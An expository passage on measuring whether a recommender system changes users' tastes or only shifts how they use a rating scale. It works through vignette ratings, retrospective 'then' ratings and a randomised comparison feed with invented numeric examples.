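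If the user's scale has shifted by the same amount everywhere, then

change in drama ratings = change in opinion + scale shift

change in the description's rating = scale shift

Of the 1.0 rise in the rating, 0.8 comes from the scale shift and 0.2 from a change in opinion. The user previously rated these dramas the same as Sam's lukewarm evening and now rates them only slightly higher.

The vignette should describe a viewer's reaction and leave out the genre. If it had described "a slow family drama with fine acting and a sad ending", a user who had come to love dramas would sincerely rate that film higher too, and subtracting the 0.8 would remove the change the service wanted to measure. A person's say in government can be described in fairly objective terms, but people differ in how much they enjoy the same film.

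The description of Sam's experience also needs to mean the same thing to the user on both dates. If the user learned from three months of recommendations that being interested for most of a film is rarer than they had thought, part of the 0.8 would be a real change in how much they value Sam's experience. If that part were 0.5, the scale shift would be only 0.3 and the change in opinion 0.7. Response consistency can also fail, for example if the user has become more generous in rating other people's evenings than their own.

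Having the user rate a second description can test whether the scale moved evenly. Suppose the user's rating for a description of a viewer who was gripped throughout rises only from 4.5 to 4.7. The distance between the two descriptions has then shrunk from 1.5 stars to 0.9, so the user now fits the same range of opinions into a smaller part of the scale. The later rating of 4 lies (4 − 3.8)/(4.7 − 3.8) = 0.22 of the way from the first description to the second, which is 3 + 0.22 × 1.5 = 3.33 on the old scale. The change in opinion is therefore 0.33 stars instead of 0.2, and most of the rise still comes from the scale.

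These estimates are too imprecise to act on for a single user. If people rate a description about as inconsistently as participants in Amatriain and colleagues' study rated films, the estimated change in opinion of 0.2 has a standard error of between 0.6 and 0.9, mostly because it depends on one description. With a thousand users who show the same average changes, the standard error falls to between 0.02 and 0.03. A service can use the method to check whether its scale has shifted across its users, but not to correct one person's stars. If the scale has shifted, the service can recalibrate its labels, as researchers suggested for Steam's review scores.

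Vignettes also help distinguish a user who enjoys all films more from one who has only become more generous with ratings, which Koren and colleagues' time-varying model could not do. The user's rating of Sam's evening should rise if they have become more generous, but not if they only enjoy films more.

Asking every user to rate vignettes about imaginary viewers would be tedious. King and colleagues developed a statistical version of their method in which only a random subsample rates the vignettes. It estimates how different kinds of people use the scale, then uses those estimates to correct everyone's ratings. This would suit a service that already surveys a small share of its users.

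### Asking people to look back

Health researchers use another method when patients rate their own quality of life before and after treatment. A patient who has lived with severe pain may later call moderate pain mild. Researchers call a change in the meaning of such self-ratings "response shift" and distinguish three kinds. Recalibration, which corresponds to scale shift, is a change in the person's standards. Reprioritisation is a change in what matters to the person, such as caring less about work and more about family. Reconceptualisation is a change in what the person thinks the question is about.

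Reprioritisation can blur the distinction between a changed scale and a changed preference. A viewer who now cares more about acting than plot may rate a well-acted drama higher. In a film recommender, this is a preference shift, because the viewer's evaluation of the film has changed. A researcher measuring how well the film met the viewer's original standards would treat it as a disturbance in the measurement.

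Researchers use the "then" rating to detect recalibration. After treatment, patients rate how they are now and, by the same standards, how they were before. In the drama example, the service would ask the user after three months to rate, by their present standards, how they felt about the ten dramas at the start. If the answer is 3.8, the original 3 and the new 3.8 describe the same opinion on two scales. The scale has again shifted by 0.8, and the opinion has changed by 4 − 3.8 = 0.2.

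This method relies on an assumption about memory instead of the assumptions about vignettes. People who believe their tastes are stable may assume that they felt then as they do now and answer 4, which would make the whole rise look like a change in the scale. People who feel they have discovered dramas may exaggerate how little they used to like them. Users probably remember ten ordinary films poorly after three months. The method is most useful alongside vignettes, because the two are likely to fail for different reasons. If the vignettes imply a scale shift of 0.8 and the then ratings imply 0.3, at least one set of assumptions is wrong.

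### A randomly assigned comparison group

Neither method shows whether the recommender caused the change. New labels or a season of unusually good television could alter the ratings of people who never used its suggestions. To find out, the service could randomly give some users a different feed for three months and ask both groups the same questions. Continuing the invented example, with averages over many users:

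| | Dramas, start | Dramas, after three months | Description, start | Description, after three months | Change in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual recommendations | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Comparison feed | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |

Ratings of dramas rose by 1.0 in the group with the usual recommendations and by 0.7 in the group with the comparison feed, so the usual recommendations added 0.3. Of this, 0.1 is scale shift and 0.2 is a change in opinion. The 0.7 rise common to both groups came entirely from scale shift. Without the comparison group, the service might have attributed the whole scale shift of 0.8 to its recommender. It would also have counted the whole 0.3 as an effect on taste if it had not had the descriptions.

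Random assignment allowed Popowski and colleagues' feed study to show that being interviewed made people rate their first feeds lower. But the study had no vignettes, so it couldn't show whether the interview changed people's standards or what they wanted from a feed.

The result again depends on the baseline, which here is the comparison feed. If the other group gets random items, the 0.2 is the shift relative to a random feed, and a chronological feed might give a different number. The service should also train the two groups' models separately, because otherwise the comparison group's recommendations would draw on behaviour that the usual feed had shaped.

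Users may welcome a shift of 0.2 toward dramas or resent it. *Solutions to preference manipulation* suggests that a recommender could show people the preferences it has inferred and let them say whether these match their broader preferences. A user who had watched a run of 1970s musicals could confirm the new taste or tell the service to treat it as an anomaly. The people in the experiment could answer a similar question about dramas, once they knew that the feed had influenced them.
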